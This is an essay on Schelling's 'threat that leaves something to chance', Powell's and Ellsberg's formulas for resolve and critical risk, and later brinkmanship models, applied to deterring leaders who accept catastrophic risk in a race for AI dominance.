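# Threats that leave something to chance against adversaries who accept catastrophic risk in pursuit of AI dominance

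## How a threat can work by leaving disaster to chance

A threat that leaves something to chance is a threat to raise the probability of a disaster that neither side fully controls, rather than to cause the disaster on purpose. The American economist Thomas Schelling set out the idea in 1960 to explain how two states able to destroy each other could still put pressure on each other. The idea is part of the theory of deterrence. Deterrence means persuading someone not to act by making them expect that they would lose more than they would gain. The coercer is the side that makes the threat, and the target is the side whose conduct the coercer wants to change.

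Schelling's threat works only if the target fears the disaster more than giving way. Superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human ability at nearly all intellectual tasks, might let the first country to build it dominate all the others. A leader who expects this could decide to accept a high chance of catastrophe to get there first. It is unclear whether a threat of shared disaster would still restrain such a leader or only add to the danger. On the ambition itself, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) point out in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that the Trump administration has announced its intention of pursuing "global AI dominance". They doubt that China is currently racing for superintelligence, but think American talk of a race could push it into one.

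### A threat that nobody would want to carry out

Schelling (1960), in *The Strategy of Conflict*, began from the fact that carrying out most strategic threats hurts the coercer as well as the target. A labor strike or a price war damages both sides, so whoever threatens one hopes not to carry it out. This problem is extreme when both sides have nuclear weapons. Suppose the United States threatens all-out war if the Soviet Union makes any move against a small neutral country, and the Soviet Union makes a modest move anyway. American leaders must then either accept a limited loss or start a war that would destroy their own country. Soviet leaders can predict which they will choose, so the threat does not deter them.

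One remedy is for the coercer to remove its own choice. American troops in Europe served as a "trip wire" because a Soviet attack would run into them and bring the United States into the war whether or not it still wanted to fight. But no government can commit itself this way to every place it would like to protect. Warning that it *may* go to war tends to work less well, because this admits that the decision is still open, and the target only has to guess what the coercer will prefer when the moment comes. If the target guesses that the coercer won't act and goes ahead, the coercer's inaction confirms the guess.

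Schelling gives the example of two people in a rowing boat. If one threatens to tip the boat over and drown them both unless his companion rows, his companion will not believe him. But if he starts rocking the boat so that it might tip over, his companion has reason to worry, because he can rock it without having decided to drown.

### Giving up part of the decision

Rocking the boat works as a threat because the boat can capsize without anyone deciding to drown. Schelling described a threat in which the coercer cannot be entirely sure whether they will end up carrying out the punishment. That uncertainty has to come from something outside the coercer's control, such as a false alarm, a mechanical failure, an officer's panic, or a misreading of the other side's intentions.

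Schelling particularly emphasized how governments make decisions. The people who take part in a crisis decision differ in their values and their estimates of the enemy, so the result may depend on who is present and how forcefully one adviser argues. An official with delegated authority may not choose as the president would have. Secrecy limits how far anyone can prepare, and some constitutional questions cannot be settled beforehand. Even an orderly government with cool-headed leaders therefore cannot say exactly what it will do. This uncertainty makes inadvertent escalation possible, in which a conflict grows into a larger war that neither side chose at the outset.

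Schelling concluded that a threat of limited war can be potent even when the coercer does not expect to win that war, because part of the threat is a small probability of a massive one. In 1960 an armoured column sent to Berlin could not have beaten the Soviet army, but it could have created a situation in which both governments tried to avoid a general war and might have failed. In his opinion, the American landing in Lebanon in 1958 had succeeded precisely because it was risky, though he cited no evidence about what Soviet leaders had thought.

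Threatening a modest risk of disaster also has an advantage over threatening certain disaster when the coercer has misjudged the target. The target may care more than the coercer supposed, or its allies may already be moving and impossible to call back. A coercer who has promised all-out war must then start it or lose credibility, while one who has created a one-in-twenty chance of war still has a 19-in-20 chance of avoiding it. The drawback is that the threat is weaker, because reducing the coercer's risk also reduces the target's.

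### The climbers and the chess game

In *Arms and Influence* (1966), Schelling pictured two climbers roped together, one of whom wants to frighten the other by going close to the edge of a cliff. If the edge is sharp, the footing firm and the air still, the climber can stand safely beside the drop and can threaten only to jump. If there are loose stones and gusts of wind, each step towards the edge adds to the chance of a slip that would take both climbers down. His earlier book similarly describes the brink of war as a curved slope that gets steeper towards the chasm. The slope is irregular, so neither the person standing on it nor anyone watching can tell quite how great the risk is.

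In brinkmanship, each side raises or tolerates a shared risk of disaster until one gives way or the disaster happens. Joshua Pollack, in Arms Control Wonk's *Thomas Schelling* (2017), traces the word to a campaign event in February 1956, where the Democratic politician Adlai Stevenson attacked Secretary of State John Foster Dulles for boasting that he had taken the country to the verge of war and back. Pollack judges that Schelling observed a practice already in use and defined it more clearly. He also notes that some theorists reject the role Schelling gave to chance because they think only people make decisions in a conflict. Pollack sides with Schelling and points to the long list of nuclear close calls.

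Schelling's variant of chess, also in *Arms and Influence*, shows the role of chance most clearly. He added a fourth result, disaster, to the usual win, loss and draw. Disaster is worse for both players than losing, and it happens at once if one player has a queen across the centre line while the other has a knight across it. Once one player's queen has crossed, a careful opponent keeps their knights back, and vice versa, because crossing second would mean choosing certain disaster. A player who threatened to cross second anyway would be like the man who says he will tip the boat over.

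Schelling then changed one rule. When the queen and the knight are both across, the referee rolls a die instead of ending the game. A one means disaster for both players, and any other number lets play continue. If both pieces are still across after the next move, the referee rolls again.

A player can now cross second and come through five times in six. That makes crossing a move that a sane player might actually choose, and the opponent has to respond to it. The danger then builds for as long as both pieces stay where they are. If the chance of disaster on each roll is one in six, the chance that disaster has struck by the end of *n* rolls is

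1 − (5/6)ⁿ

| Rolls of the die | Chance of disaster by then |
|---|---|
| 1 | 17% |
| 2 | 31% |
| 3 | 42% |
| 5 | 60% |
| 10 | 84% |

In the original version, a stand-off could last forever without harming either player. Under the new rule, each turn of waiting exposes both players to another one-in-six chance of disaster, so the pressure grows even if neither does anything more. Either player can stop the rolling by withdrawing a piece, but each would prefer that the other do it.

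Surviving a few rolls does not make the next one safer. Schelling made the same point about real crises. If the Soviet Union ran a risk of accidental war and no war came, it had little reason to think that repeating the act would be less risky, just as surviving Russian roulette is no reason to think the game is harmless. But players do learn about each other from the rolls. An opponent who has stayed through four is probably not about to withdraw, which gives the other player a reason to reconsider staying.

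Risk is harder to calculate in a real crisis than in the die example. Leaders do not know the odds on each turn, and the odds change with what both sides do. Two governments can watch the same events and estimate very different odds, and one of them may not notice that anyone is risking disaster.

### Threats to make someone stop

Deterring a target from starting something is easier than compelling it to stop. A coercer can often deter by taking up a position and waiting, because the target has to make the next move. But the coercer usually has to act first to compel a target to change what it is already doing. Demanding that a rival halt an AI project already under way is one of these harder cases.

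Schelling imagined a small black box with a roulette wheel inside. The coercer sets it running, shows the target that nobody can switch it off until the target complies, and tells the target the probability that it will set off total war on any given day. The coercer never has to decide to start the war. A smaller risk can be better than a larger one, because a box that is already running can set off war before the target has had time to comply. An excessive deterrent threat, by contrast, may be more than is needed but does no harm so long as the target obeys. Schelling suggested a risk of 1 per cent for each week of refusal. At a constant rate, the chance of disaster would reach about 41 per cent after a year, so even this low weekly risk gives the target only a limited time to comply.

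### What the threat needs

A threat that leaves disaster to chance can work only if the target sees the risk, believes it is real, would rather give way than suffer disaster, and is still able to stop.

For the threat to work, the target must see that the risk depends on its own behaviour. Otherwise the danger gives it no reason to act differently. Schelling's example was a Soviet government that notices the danger of accidental war rising when it presses other countries and falling when it relaxes.

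A government has to make the risk believable through actions that leave everyone less sure of keeping events under control, such as bringing in new weapons or committing more troops. It cannot simply announce that it was 2 per cent ready for all-out war yesterday and is 7 per cent ready today. Few governments want to advertise that they are prone to error, but Schelling thought they did not need to, because the other side would understand it anyway. That seems optimistic if the adversary assumes every dangerous move is just for show.

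The target must also be able to stop in time, and stopping must make it safer. A leader who cannot control his forces or allies cannot comply, however frightened he is. If he expects the coercer to attack even after he gives way, he has no reason to comply. Schelling noted that a threat of massive destruction may deter an enemy only if it also implies a promise not to destroy him if he complies.

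When the target is a leader bent on AI dominance, the hardest condition to meet is that the target prefers giving way to running the risk. The target has to weigh a chance of disaster against a chance of winning, and so may hold out even if it would rather lose than die. In *Arms and Influence*, Schelling observed that if disaster is only somewhat worse than losing, the side that is losing may have more reason to create the risk and less reason to be deterred by it. That side can let the risk continue and wait for the other to back down.

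This quality is called resolve, and it is measured as the highest risk of disaster a side would accept if doing so were sure to bring victory. A risk-acceptant leader has very high resolve, which may come from a large prize, dread of losing, indifference to disaster or a taste for gambling. Such a leader need not be mad. Schelling remarked that madmen, like small children, often cannot be controlled by threats, but a leader who thinks that coming second in AI means national ruin may be calculating quite carefully.

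A leader who does not believe in the danger, either because the coercer seems to be bluffing or because disaster seems impossible, will press on just as a gambler would. Better evidence might change that leader's mind, but it would not sway a gambler who already accepts the odds and likes them. Against a gambler, a coercer may have to resort to denial, which means stopping an adversary from getting what it wants, whether or not it is afraid.

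Even a proud and stubborn leader might find it easier to back away from a shared risk than to give in to an ultimatum. Giving in to an ultimatum means publicly bowing to the rival who issued it. Schelling pointed out that an impersonal danger allows a different kind of retreat. The leader can step back from a situation that has become too dangerous for everyone and present this at home as prudence. This makes retreat less humiliating, so it should help most with leaders who hold out for fear of humiliation. It helps much less with a leader who wants the prize itself, because stepping back still means giving it up.

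### Two different disasters

Schelling's players faced a single disaster, general nuclear war. With AI there are two: a war that grows out of attempts to stop a rival's project, and loss of control, in which the builders of an AI system can no longer constrain or correct what it does. The difference between them affects what a threat can do. Rendall and colleagues treat them as distinct dangers of an AI race, alongside the older danger of being overtaken. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) also lists great-power conflict and loss of control separately.

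The risk of war is close to Schelling's game. A state that fears a rival's lead might launch cyberattacks on the rival's project or strike its data centres, and the rival might retaliate. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over activity that looks harmless. But they think either might risk nuclear war, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis, to prevent a rival from gaining a decisive advantage, especially if the rival's AI were visibly improving itself very quickly. The coercer creates this risk when it attacks or prepares to attack, and the target adds to it by continuing the project or retaliating. Either can reduce the risk, the coercer by calling off its attacks and the target by halting the project, unless both have already lost control of events.

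An AI race could raise the risk of war even if nobody makes a threat. It could hurry states into automating military decisions, and it could leave them unsure who is ahead, which makes miscalculation in a crisis more likely. Schelling observed that this sort of mechanism can exist whether or not anyone realises it. Deliberate threats add to the risk. Under a proposal called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), states would deter bids for AI dominance by being ready to sabotage one another's projects. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, in *Against racing to AGI* (2025), argue that MAIM can slow development only if the leading actors believe that pressing ahead carries a substantial risk of sabotage or military escalation. They treat the escalation risk as a real drawback of the policy, but note that an unrestrained race would raise it too. If rivals hold back because they fear escalation, a coercer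 cannot remove that danger without weakening the deterrent.

Loss of control works differently. Whoever builds the system creates the risk, and it falls on everyone, including states that have built nothing. The builder can end the risk by stopping, but only if it stops in time. Rendall and colleagues argue that people could stop a hostile or misdirected AI only before it reached superintelligence. A player in the chess game can withdraw a piece after any roll that has not ended the game, but an AI builder may pass the last chance to stop without knowing it.

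A rival who holds back does not remove the danger either. In a nuclear stand-off where both sides can retaliate, waiting preserves the peace. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models an AI race in which a player who waits has no effect on the likelihood of catastrophe. This can hold only while someone else keeps building, since if everyone waited there would be no system to lose control of. A coercer facing a determined builder is in that position. It cannot offer to remove the risk of losing control in return for good behaviour, because that risk comes from the builder's project, and if it races as well it adds a second source of the same risk. Unless it can disable the project outright, the shared risk it can raise or lower is the risk of war, and it has to use that against a leader who may already have accepted the risk of losing control of AI.

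## How much risk a leader will run

In Schelling's chess game, a player whose piece has crossed the centre line must decide how many rolls of the die to risk before pulling back. The political scientist Robert Powell worked out what that decision depends on in *Nuclear Deterrence Theory, Nuclear Proliferation, and National Missile Defense* (2003). President George W. Bush had just ordered the deployment of a national missile defence. Starting from a formula for resolve, Powell examined how the United States would fare in a crisis with a small nuclear state whose leaders might be more willing to run risks.

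### A formula for resolve

In Powell's model, a crisis can end in three ways for each side: it wins because the other side backs down, it backs down itself, or events get out of control and both sides suffer the disaster. Here *w* is the value of winning, *s* is the loss from submitting and *d* is the loss from disaster.

Suppose a leader could be certain of winning if he first ran a risk *r* of disaster. He would gain *w* with probability 1 − *r* and lose *d* with probability *r*. If he submits instead, he loses *s* for sure. Running the risk is at least as good as submitting when

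w(1 − r) − dr ≥ −s

Solving for *r* gives the largest risk he would accept, which is his resolve:

R = (w + s) / (w + d)

The top of the fraction is the gap between winning and submitting, and the bottom is the gap between winning and disaster. A leader is resolute when the first gap is nearly as large as the second, meaning that submitting would be almost as bad for him as disaster.

The invented numbers in the table below illustrate how the parts work. In the first row, disaster is 19 times as bad as submitting, and the leader will accept a 10 per cent risk of disaster.

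| Leader | w | s | d | Resolve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 10 | 10 | 190 | 10% |
| Bigger prize | 50 | 10 | 190 | 25% |
| More dread of losing | 10 | 50 | 190 | 30% |
| Bigger prize and more dread | 50 | 50 | 190 | 42% |
| Less concern about disaster | 10 | 10 | 40 | 40% |
| Losing as bad as disaster | 10 | 190 | 190 | 100% |

A leader with much more at stake and a leader who merely cares less about disaster have almost the same resolve, at 42 and 40 per cent respectively, so an opponent would have trouble telling them apart in a crisis.

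Increasing the loss from submitting raises a leader's resolve more than increasing the prize by the same amount, because a bigger prize also gives the leader more to lose if disaster strikes. To raise the first leader's resolve to 90 per cent, the prize would have to grow from 10 to 1,610, while the loss from submitting would only have to grow from 10 to 170. No prize, however large, can raise resolve to 100 per cent as long as disaster is worse than submitting. For a leader racing towards superintelligence, the belief that coming second means ruin may therefore matter more than the hope of ruling the world.

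Resolve reaches 100 per cent when *d* equals *s*. If the leader prefers disaster to submitting, no level of risk will deter him. Powell excludes this case from his model by assuming that both sides regard disaster as the worst outcome.

The idea is older than Powell's formula. Daniel Ellsberg, an analyst at the American research institute RAND, lectured on coercion in Boston in 1959. *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail*, one of these lectures, which RAND reprinted as Ellsberg (1968), describes a threatener who can punish or not and a victim who can comply or resist. Ellsberg used "critical risk" to mean how sure of punishment the victim must be before it prefers to comply.

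*The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices* (Ellsberg, 1960) gave a formula for a related problem, in which a Soviet government decides whether to launch a surprise nuclear attack. Waiting gives the best outcome if the United States never attacks and the worst if it does. Striking first falls in between. The critical risk is the difference in value to the Soviet government between peace and striking first, divided by the difference between peace and being struck first. This fraction has the same form as Powell's, but here the cautious choice is to start a war. A Soviet government that thought an American attack more likely than its critical risk would strike first. Frightening a leader therefore helps only if backing down is then his safest choice. *Crisis Bargaining, Escalation, and MAD* (Powell, 1987) later gave resolve and critical risk a firmer basis in game theory, and cited Ellsberg's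 lecture.

### Danger that the leader does not see

A leader compares the greatest risk he will accept, his critical risk, with the risk he perceives, which may be far from the true one. Ellsberg returned to this comparison after American bombing had failed to make North Vietnam's leaders stop supporting the insurgency in the South. In *"Coercive Diplomacy" in the Light of Vietnam*, Ellsberg (1970) wrote that the coercer's problem is to make the perceived risk greater than the critical risk. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, American officials thought that Soviet leaders could remove their missiles without endangering their regime, so a moderate risk might be enough to persuade them. Ellsberg judged that North Vietnam's critical risk was much higher and its perceived risk much lower, and that the United States could do little about either.

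Ellsberg's judgement carries some weight because he had taken part in American policy during both episodes. But he had no measure of North Vietnam's critical risk apart from its refusal to yield, and it is easy to call a government's critical risk high after it has refused. He also noted that many American officials believed at the time that North Vietnam had less at stake than the United States did. A coercer can therefore badly misjudge the target's resolve even when its own experts have studied the case.

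Disbelief in the risk can make a cautious leader behave like a reckless one. Suppose a leader's resolve, the highest chance of disaster he will accept, is 10 per cent, but he perceives only a tenth of the true risk. When the true chance of disaster is 50 per cent, he thinks it is 5 per cent and carries on. He would reach his limit only when disaster was certain, so he never stops. If better evidence led him to see half the true risk, he would stop when the true chance reached 20 per cent.

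Powell's model does not cover this kind of mistake, because both sides in it know how fast the risk is growing and are unsure only about each other.

A leader may doubt that rivals will go to war over his AI project, or that he could lose control of what he builds. Doubting that he could lose control can make him harder to deter with the threat of war. Suppose his resolve is 40 per cent, meaning that he will accept at most a 40 per cent chance of disaster rather than give way. Suppose also that he thinks war and loss of control would be equally bad, and he could avoid both by giving way. If he believes that his project carries a 20 per cent chance of loss of control, he will accept at most a 25 per cent chance of war as well, because the two together leave him a 60 per cent chance of escaping disaster (0.8 × 0.75). If he thinks his AI is perfectly safe, he will accept up to a 40 per cent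 chance of war.

Persuading the leader that his own project is dangerous should therefore make a threat of war more effective, but not if he expects a rival to build an equally dangerous system once he gives way. He would then face the same risk of loss of control whatever he did, and would again accept a 40 per cent chance of war.

### Why leaders accept high risk

A large prize, dread of losing, indifference to disaster and a taste for gambling can each produce the same high resolve. How a coercer should respond depends on which of them is the cause.

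If the leader wants the gains from AI dominance, the coercer can try to reduce them. A lead in AI is less attractive if other states can quickly copy the system or keep nuclear forces that the leader could not disable. Denial also works against this motive, because a leader has little reason to run a risk for something he doesn't expect to get.

A leader who dreads losing needs to know that he can give way and survive. Assurances help, while harsh demands do harm because they make submitting worse for him. During the Cuban missile crisis, as Ellsberg recounts, President Kennedy's private ultimatum came with an assurance that American missiles would leave Turkey soon afterward. Telling a rival that stopping its AI project would be the first of many concessions makes it harder for the rival to give way.

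Dread of losing can also be personal. Ellsberg collected documents on American decisions about Vietnam in 1961 for the Pentagon Papers, the government's secret history of the war. He noticed that advisers recommended a course because it was the only one with any chance of winning, or the only one that avoided clear defeat in the short run, without estimating how likely it was to fail or how bad failure would be. In *The Desperate Proposal Pattern* (1999), he observed that these arguments usually succeeded. They make sense only for someone who counts every victory as 1 and every defeat as 0, whether the defeat is a lost election or a ruined country. In Powell's terms, *d* equals *s* for such a person, and resolve is 100 per cent.

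Ellsberg thought that leaders would accept a *chance* of catastrophe later to avoid a certain humiliation now, but he did not think that a sane leader would choose a certain catastrophe over losing office. Powell's formula does not capture this difference, since it treats a 99 per cent chance of disaster as only slightly better than a certain one. If Ellsberg is right, a leader could press on through very high risks and still stop if disaster became certain. A threat that leaves something to chance would be poorly suited to deterring such a leader, because it always leaves him some hope of escape. He might be more likely to stop if he had a way to do so that he did not have to regard as defeat.

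Ellsberg went further and proposed as an empirical rule that people in power will endanger any number of others to avoid a sure loss of power. That is a lot to conclude from a pattern he first found in decisions about one war. The pattern itself should be familiar, since governments sometimes defend dangerous policies by saying that the alternatives are sure to fail.

An indifferent leader has a low *d*. He may expect to survive the disaster, or he may care about something it would leave intact. Making the disaster worse for everyone else won't move him much. The coercer has to threaten something the leader does care about, such as his hold on power, or hope that the officials whose cooperation he needs are less indifferent than he is.

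A leader's taste for gambling is harder to find in the formula. Ellsberg explained in 1960 that the numbers he gave to outcomes reflect how a decision-maker chooses between gambles as well as how he ranks the outcomes. Two leaders might describe war as equally terrible, yet one will accept a 10 per cent chance of it and the other 40 per cent. Disaster must be closer to submitting in the second leader's numbers, even if he thinks war is just as terrible. His choices alone don't show whether he is indifferent to disaster or enjoys a gamble.

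Whether the leader is a gambler or indifferent affects how the coercer should punish him. A gambler finds a small chance of a huge loss more bearable than a sure loss of the same average size. A certain penalty, such as losing access to advanced chips for as long as the project continues, should therefore work better against him than a chance of war. An indifferent leader might ignore both.

### Tolerating danger and making use of it

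Some readers of Schelling have taken brinkmanship to mean that leaders should be keen to run risks. Powell cites the political scientist Richard Betts, who called it a "risk-maximizing approach", and the historian Marc Trachtenberg, who made a similar assumption. Powell thinks this misreads the theory. Leaders can hate any increase in danger and still accept it because they hate backing down more. He thinks Trachtenberg's own findings on the Cuban missile crisis fit this account. American leaders believed that war could come without anyone choosing it and accepted some risk of it, and neither side had to be keen on danger to act as it did.

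A leader who only tolerates danger will take a safer route to the same goal if offered one. He may welcome a hotline or an agreement to keep AI out of nuclear command systems, so long as he can continue his project. Another leader may want the danger because it frightens his opponent, and he will turn down such offers because they would reduce that pressure. Both leaders might have a resolve of 40 per cent, since the formula gives only the level of risk at which each would stop, not whether he tries to reach it quickly.

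Powell's model can't directly represent this second kind of behaviour, because the risk rises with time whatever the two sides do and each side decides only when to quit. Powell didn't let leaders speed up or slow down the danger because that would have made the mathematics far more complicated.

The model shows why a leader might want to seem reckless. An opponent who thinks he is tough will quit sooner, so the leader can safely push harder and does better on average. Ellsberg had listed related techniques in his 1959 lecture. When carrying out a threat would hurt the threatener, he can make it more plausible by leaving the victim unsure what would be rational, by appearing irrational, or, like Hitler, by being irrational. A coercer can't take a leader's talk of accepting catastrophe at face value, because a cautious leader who wanted to frighten his rivals would say the same.

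### An auction in which both sides pay

Resolve is the upper limit on the risk a leader will run, and leaders in Powell's model usually stop well below it. He compared a crisis to an auction in which governments bid risk instead of money. Only the winner pays in an ordinary auction, but both sides in a crisis are exposed to the danger until one of them quits. Both therefore run the risk set by the lower bid. If one government will let the risk reach 8 per cent and the other will let it reach only 3 per cent, both run a 3 per cent risk. The first government wins, and the second gains nothing from having run the same risk.

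A leader deciding whether to hold on for one more moment must weigh the chance that the other side is about to quit against the chance that disaster is about to strike. For the first leader in the table, the other side's quitting would leave him 20 better off than submitting, because he would gain 10 instead of losing 10. Disaster would leave him 180 worse off than submitting. Holding on therefore makes sense only if, in that moment, the other side is at least nine times as likely to quit as disaster is to strike. For a leader whose resolve is 90 per cent, holding on makes sense even if the other side is only one-ninth as likely to quit as disaster is to strike.

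In what Powell calls his nominal case, each side thinks there is an even chance that the other's resolve is 10 per cent or less. A side whose own resolve is 10 per cent would accept a 10 per cent risk in return for certain victory, but it runs a risk of only about 1.5 per cent because holding out longer gives it only a somewhat better chance of winning. Powell meant these numbers to be suggestive, and they are not a forecast of how dangerous a real crisis would be. *We haven't got but one more day* (Dixit, McAdams and Skeath, 2023) applied a two-sided model of brinkmanship to the Cuban missile crisis to see what later governments could learn from it.

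The risk stops growing when either side quits, so if a leader never will, his opponent determines how dangerous the crisis becomes by choosing how long to stay in. Powell found that raising one side's resolve beyond about 70 per cent adds little to the risk it runs, because in the nominal case the other side has very probably quit by then. A coercer facing a leader who will never quit can keep the risk low by giving up early, but then it loses. The longer it stays in, hoping he will eventually become frightened, the greater the danger to both sides.

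If both sides know which of them is more resolute, there should be no crisis. The less resolute side knows it would be outlasted, and holding out would expose it to the shared risk, so it does better to give way at the start. This is true even if neither side knows exactly how resolute the other is.

Crises happen when each side thinks it may be the tougher one. Powell took a state with a resolve of 10 per cent and varied what it believed about its opponent. When the state was 90 per cent confident that its opponent was less resolute, there was little danger. The danger rose as the state became less sure, then fell again as it became confident that its opponent was more resolute. A leader known to be reckless may therefore cause fewer crises than one whose rivals are unsure how resolute he is, though the reckless leader gets his way more often.

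The more resolute side does not always win in Powell's earlier models. In the 1987 model, the side with the weakest resolve sometimes prevailed, and some states were more likely to escalate against a more resolute adversary. In *Nuclear Brinkmanship with Two-Sided Incomplete Information*, Powell (1988) argued that the usual description of brinkmanship as a contest of resolve is misleading, because a state could become less likely to prevail as its resolve increased. Much depends on the order of moves and on what each side believes when it moves.

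Kenkel and Schram (2024), in *Mechanism Design Goes to Nuclear War*, looked for results that don't depend on such details. They proved that in any contest of nerves, a more resolute side takes riskier actions and gets a better payoff on average. This doesn't contradict Powell's earlier models, because a side can get a better average payoff without winning more often. In their example, a defender can choose a mild response, with a 5 per cent risk of war and 40 per cent of the disputed prize if war is avoided, or a strong one, with a 20 per cent risk of war and 75 per cent of the prize. The mild response is better for a defender that would lose twice the value of the prize in a war, but the strong one is better if it would lose only as much as the prize is worth.

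Kenkel and Schram also found that this pattern can reverse when the responses require spending money or losing lives. A state that would do well in a nuclear war may also have good conventional forces, which may give it a cheap and fairly safe way to get much of what it wants. It then has less reason to risk nuclear war. They suggest that North Korea may be in the opposite position, willing to raise the nuclear risk but with few other ways to apply pressure. The same could be true of a state that is behind in AI and has no way to slow the leader except by threatening war.

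*Nuclear Brinkmanship, Limited War, and Military Power* (2015) points out that standard accounts of brinkmanship give almost no role to the balance of forces, although leaders in some real crises seem to have had to choose between using more military power and keeping the risk down. *Threading the Needle* (2025) argues that a coercer can sometimes avoid this choice by threatening a limited conventional success that stays below the level at which war would spread. Such a threat relies partly on denial, so it can work on a leader who is not frightened by shared risk.

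### Facing a state that minds disaster less

American officials often called states such as North Korea "rogues" and sometimes described them as impossible to deter. Powell found little evidence that they were. He defined a rogue as a state that is more determined to prevail than an ordinary one and will therefore run a greater risk of retaliation. Its leaders are not mad, because they still prefer backing down to nuclear destruction. Their behaviour depends on the same three quantities as any other leader's.

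In Powell's game, the United States first decides whether to intervene against a small nuclear state. If it does, the small state decides whether to resist. The two sides compete over who will run more risk only if the small state resists. Each side has a threshold of resolve below which it would rather stay out.

The more resolute the United States believes the small state to be, the less likely it is to intervene, and the more likely the small state is to resist an intervention. The chance that a confrontation goes out of control rises at first, because it becomes less clear who would back down, and then falls once the small state is clearly the more resolute. Throughout, the small state does better and the United States does worse. Shared risk favours the side that minds it less, so a coercer who relies on it against such a state is at a disadvantage.

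How much risk a leader will run can depend as much on the issue in dispute as on the leader's character. Powell expects the small state to be clearly more resolute than the United States when its regime's survival is at stake, even if its leaders are not rogues. Its nuclear weapons should therefore do a lot to deter American attempts to overthrow the regime. Over lesser issues, it is less clear which side is more resolute, and a crisis is more likely.

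A demand to stop an AI project could fall on either side of this line. A government that sees AI as one industry among several might give way fairly easily. One that believes its survival depends on building superintelligence first would be in the position of the regime fighting for its life. But the coercer may believe the same about its own survival if the rival succeeds. Both would then have a great deal to lose by submitting, and neither could be confident that the other would quit first. On Powell's account, the danger is greatest in this case, because even the side willing to run less risk may be willing to run a lot.

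Could the coercer make itself more resolute instead? Powell's analysis of missile defence is about exactly this. A defence that stops a share *e* of the damage reduces the cost of disaster from *d* to (1 − *e*)*d*, and the state behaves as if its resolve were

R(e) = (w + s) / (w + (1 − e)d)

With the numbers from the first row of the table, a defence that is 50 per cent effective raises resolve from 10 to 19 per cent, and one that is 90 per cent effective raises it to 69 per cent. Most of the gain comes only when the defence is already very good, which agrees with Powell's finding that moderate defences hardly change whether the United States intervenes or the small state resists.

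Better defences also make the United States push harder. Against a rogue state that was previously more resolute, this makes it less clear which side is more resolute, and the chance of a nuclear attack rises. In Powell's calculations, the defence has to be almost perfect before an attack becomes less likely than with no defence. Even the chance that a weapon hits the United States rises at first, although the defence stops some of them. American leaders in Powell's model know how well the defence works, so the added risk does not come from overconfidence. They accept it because they are now more likely to get their way, and on average they gain from having the defence.

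## When adding shared risk weakens deterrence

A coercer whose target will not give way may be tempted to make the situation more dangerous by moving more forces into contact with the other side, putting them on higher alert, or giving local commanders more discretion. The coercer also faces the added danger, which can make it less willing to continue. The outcome depends largely on whether either side can still withdraw once the danger has begun.

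### Making the risk grow faster

In *Brinkmanship and Nuclear Deterrence* (1986), the economist Barry Nalebuff studied a simple case in which two sides share a growing risk of disaster and either can end it at any moment by quitting. He found that if the risk grows faster, both sides quit sooner and the total risk they run is unchanged, a result he called the neutrality of escalation.

In Powell's auction example, one government quits when the risk reaches 3 per cent, while the other would have gone on to 8 per cent. The less resolute government quits after three days if the risk grows by 1 percentage point a day, and after one day if it grows by 3 points a day, but the outcome is the same. The faster pace doesn't change either government's limit. Holding on a little longer is as good or bad a bet as before, because the danger grows three times as fast but the opponent also gives up three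 times as fast.

*Informational Effects in Conflict Escalation* (2026) reports a similar result for confrontations that pass through stages, such as from a limited engagement to a wider war. Under one of its assumptions, the probability that the two sides settle before disaster does not depend on how likely disaster is at one stage compared with another. The result holds for a particular pattern of play, but contests of this kind can have other equilibria, in which two identical sides behave differently.

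If neutrality holds, speeding up the danger gets a coercer an answer earlier but makes it no more likely to win. Neutrality also requires that a side can stop the moment it wants to. Suppose a government needs two days to get its forces to stand down after deciding to quit. At 1 per cent a day, those two days expose both sides to a further risk of about 2 per cent; at 10 per cent a day, the further risk is 19 per cent. A coercer who speeds up the danger may therefore cause a disaster after its opponent has decided to back down.

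Dixit and colleagues built a model in which the risk of disaster rises each day on a schedule that neither side controls. The players who fear disaster most concede early, so those who remain are increasingly tough. Some would lose less from disaster than from conceding, and they hold out to the end. Dixit and colleagues guessed that one player in ten on each side is like this. Making the risk rise faster would not make such a player concede. It would only give the opponent less time to recognize that and give way.

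### A war that neither side can call off

The danger may instead come from fighting, so that a government accepts it all at once when it decides to fight. Schram (2025), in *Conflicts that Leave Something to Chance*, modelled this case. A defender holds something that a challenger wants, and both have nuclear weapons. The defender is the coercer here, since it is trying to deter the challenger, who is the target. Each side knows how much the other cares. The game has three moves:

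1. The defender chooses how strongly to arm. Its choice fixes *p*, its chance of winning a conventional war, and a higher *p* costs more.
2. The challenger decides whether to challenge. If it doesn't, the defender keeps the prize.
3. If the challenger does challenge, the defender either yields the prize or fights.

Once the war begins, neither side makes any further decisions. The war can end in a conventional victory for one side or in a nuclear exchange that neither intended. Schram described both kinds of ending with hazard rates. A hazard rate is the chance, per unit of time, that an event happens if it has not happened yet.

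The nuclear hazard is *n*. It is zero in a world without nuclear weapons, and it is higher when forces are prone to accidents or when officers far from the capital can launch on their own authority. The hazard of a conventional ending is α/(p(1 − p)), where α sets the general pace of wars. This fraction is smallest when *p* is one half, because evenly matched armies fight for longest. The total hazard is

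h = n + α/(p(1 − p))

The war lasts 1/h on average, and the chance that it ends in a nuclear exchange is n/h.

Each side also has a value *v* for the prize, a running cost *c* for every unit of time spent fighting, and a loss *N* if the war turns nuclear. With each side's own values in the formula, the payoffs from war are

Defender: [αv/(1 − p) − c − nN] / h

Challenger: [αv/p − c − nN] / h

These payoffs leave out what the defender paid to arm, because it has spent that money whether or not it fights. Yielding is then worth 0 to the defender, and staying out is worth 0 to the challenger. Deterrence therefore requires a war payoff of at least 0 for the defender and at most 0 for the challenger. If the defender would rather yield than fight, the challenger can take the prize without a war, however much a war would have hurt it.

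A higher nuclear hazard lowers both payoffs. Lowering the challenger's helps deterrence, while lowering the defender's can destroy it.

### A worked example

Suppose the two sides are evenly matched (*p* = 0.5), α is 0.05, and each side values the prize at 10. While fighting, the challenger loses 1.2 per unit of time and the defender loses 0.5. The defender would lose 200 in a nuclear war.

| | No nuclear risk | Nuclear hazard of 0.01 |
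|---|---|---|
| Average length of the war | 5.0 | 4.8 |
| Chance that it turns nuclear | 0% | 4.8% |
| Defender's payoff from fighting | +2.5 | −7.1 |
| Challenger's payoff from fighting | −1.0 | −0.95 or worse |
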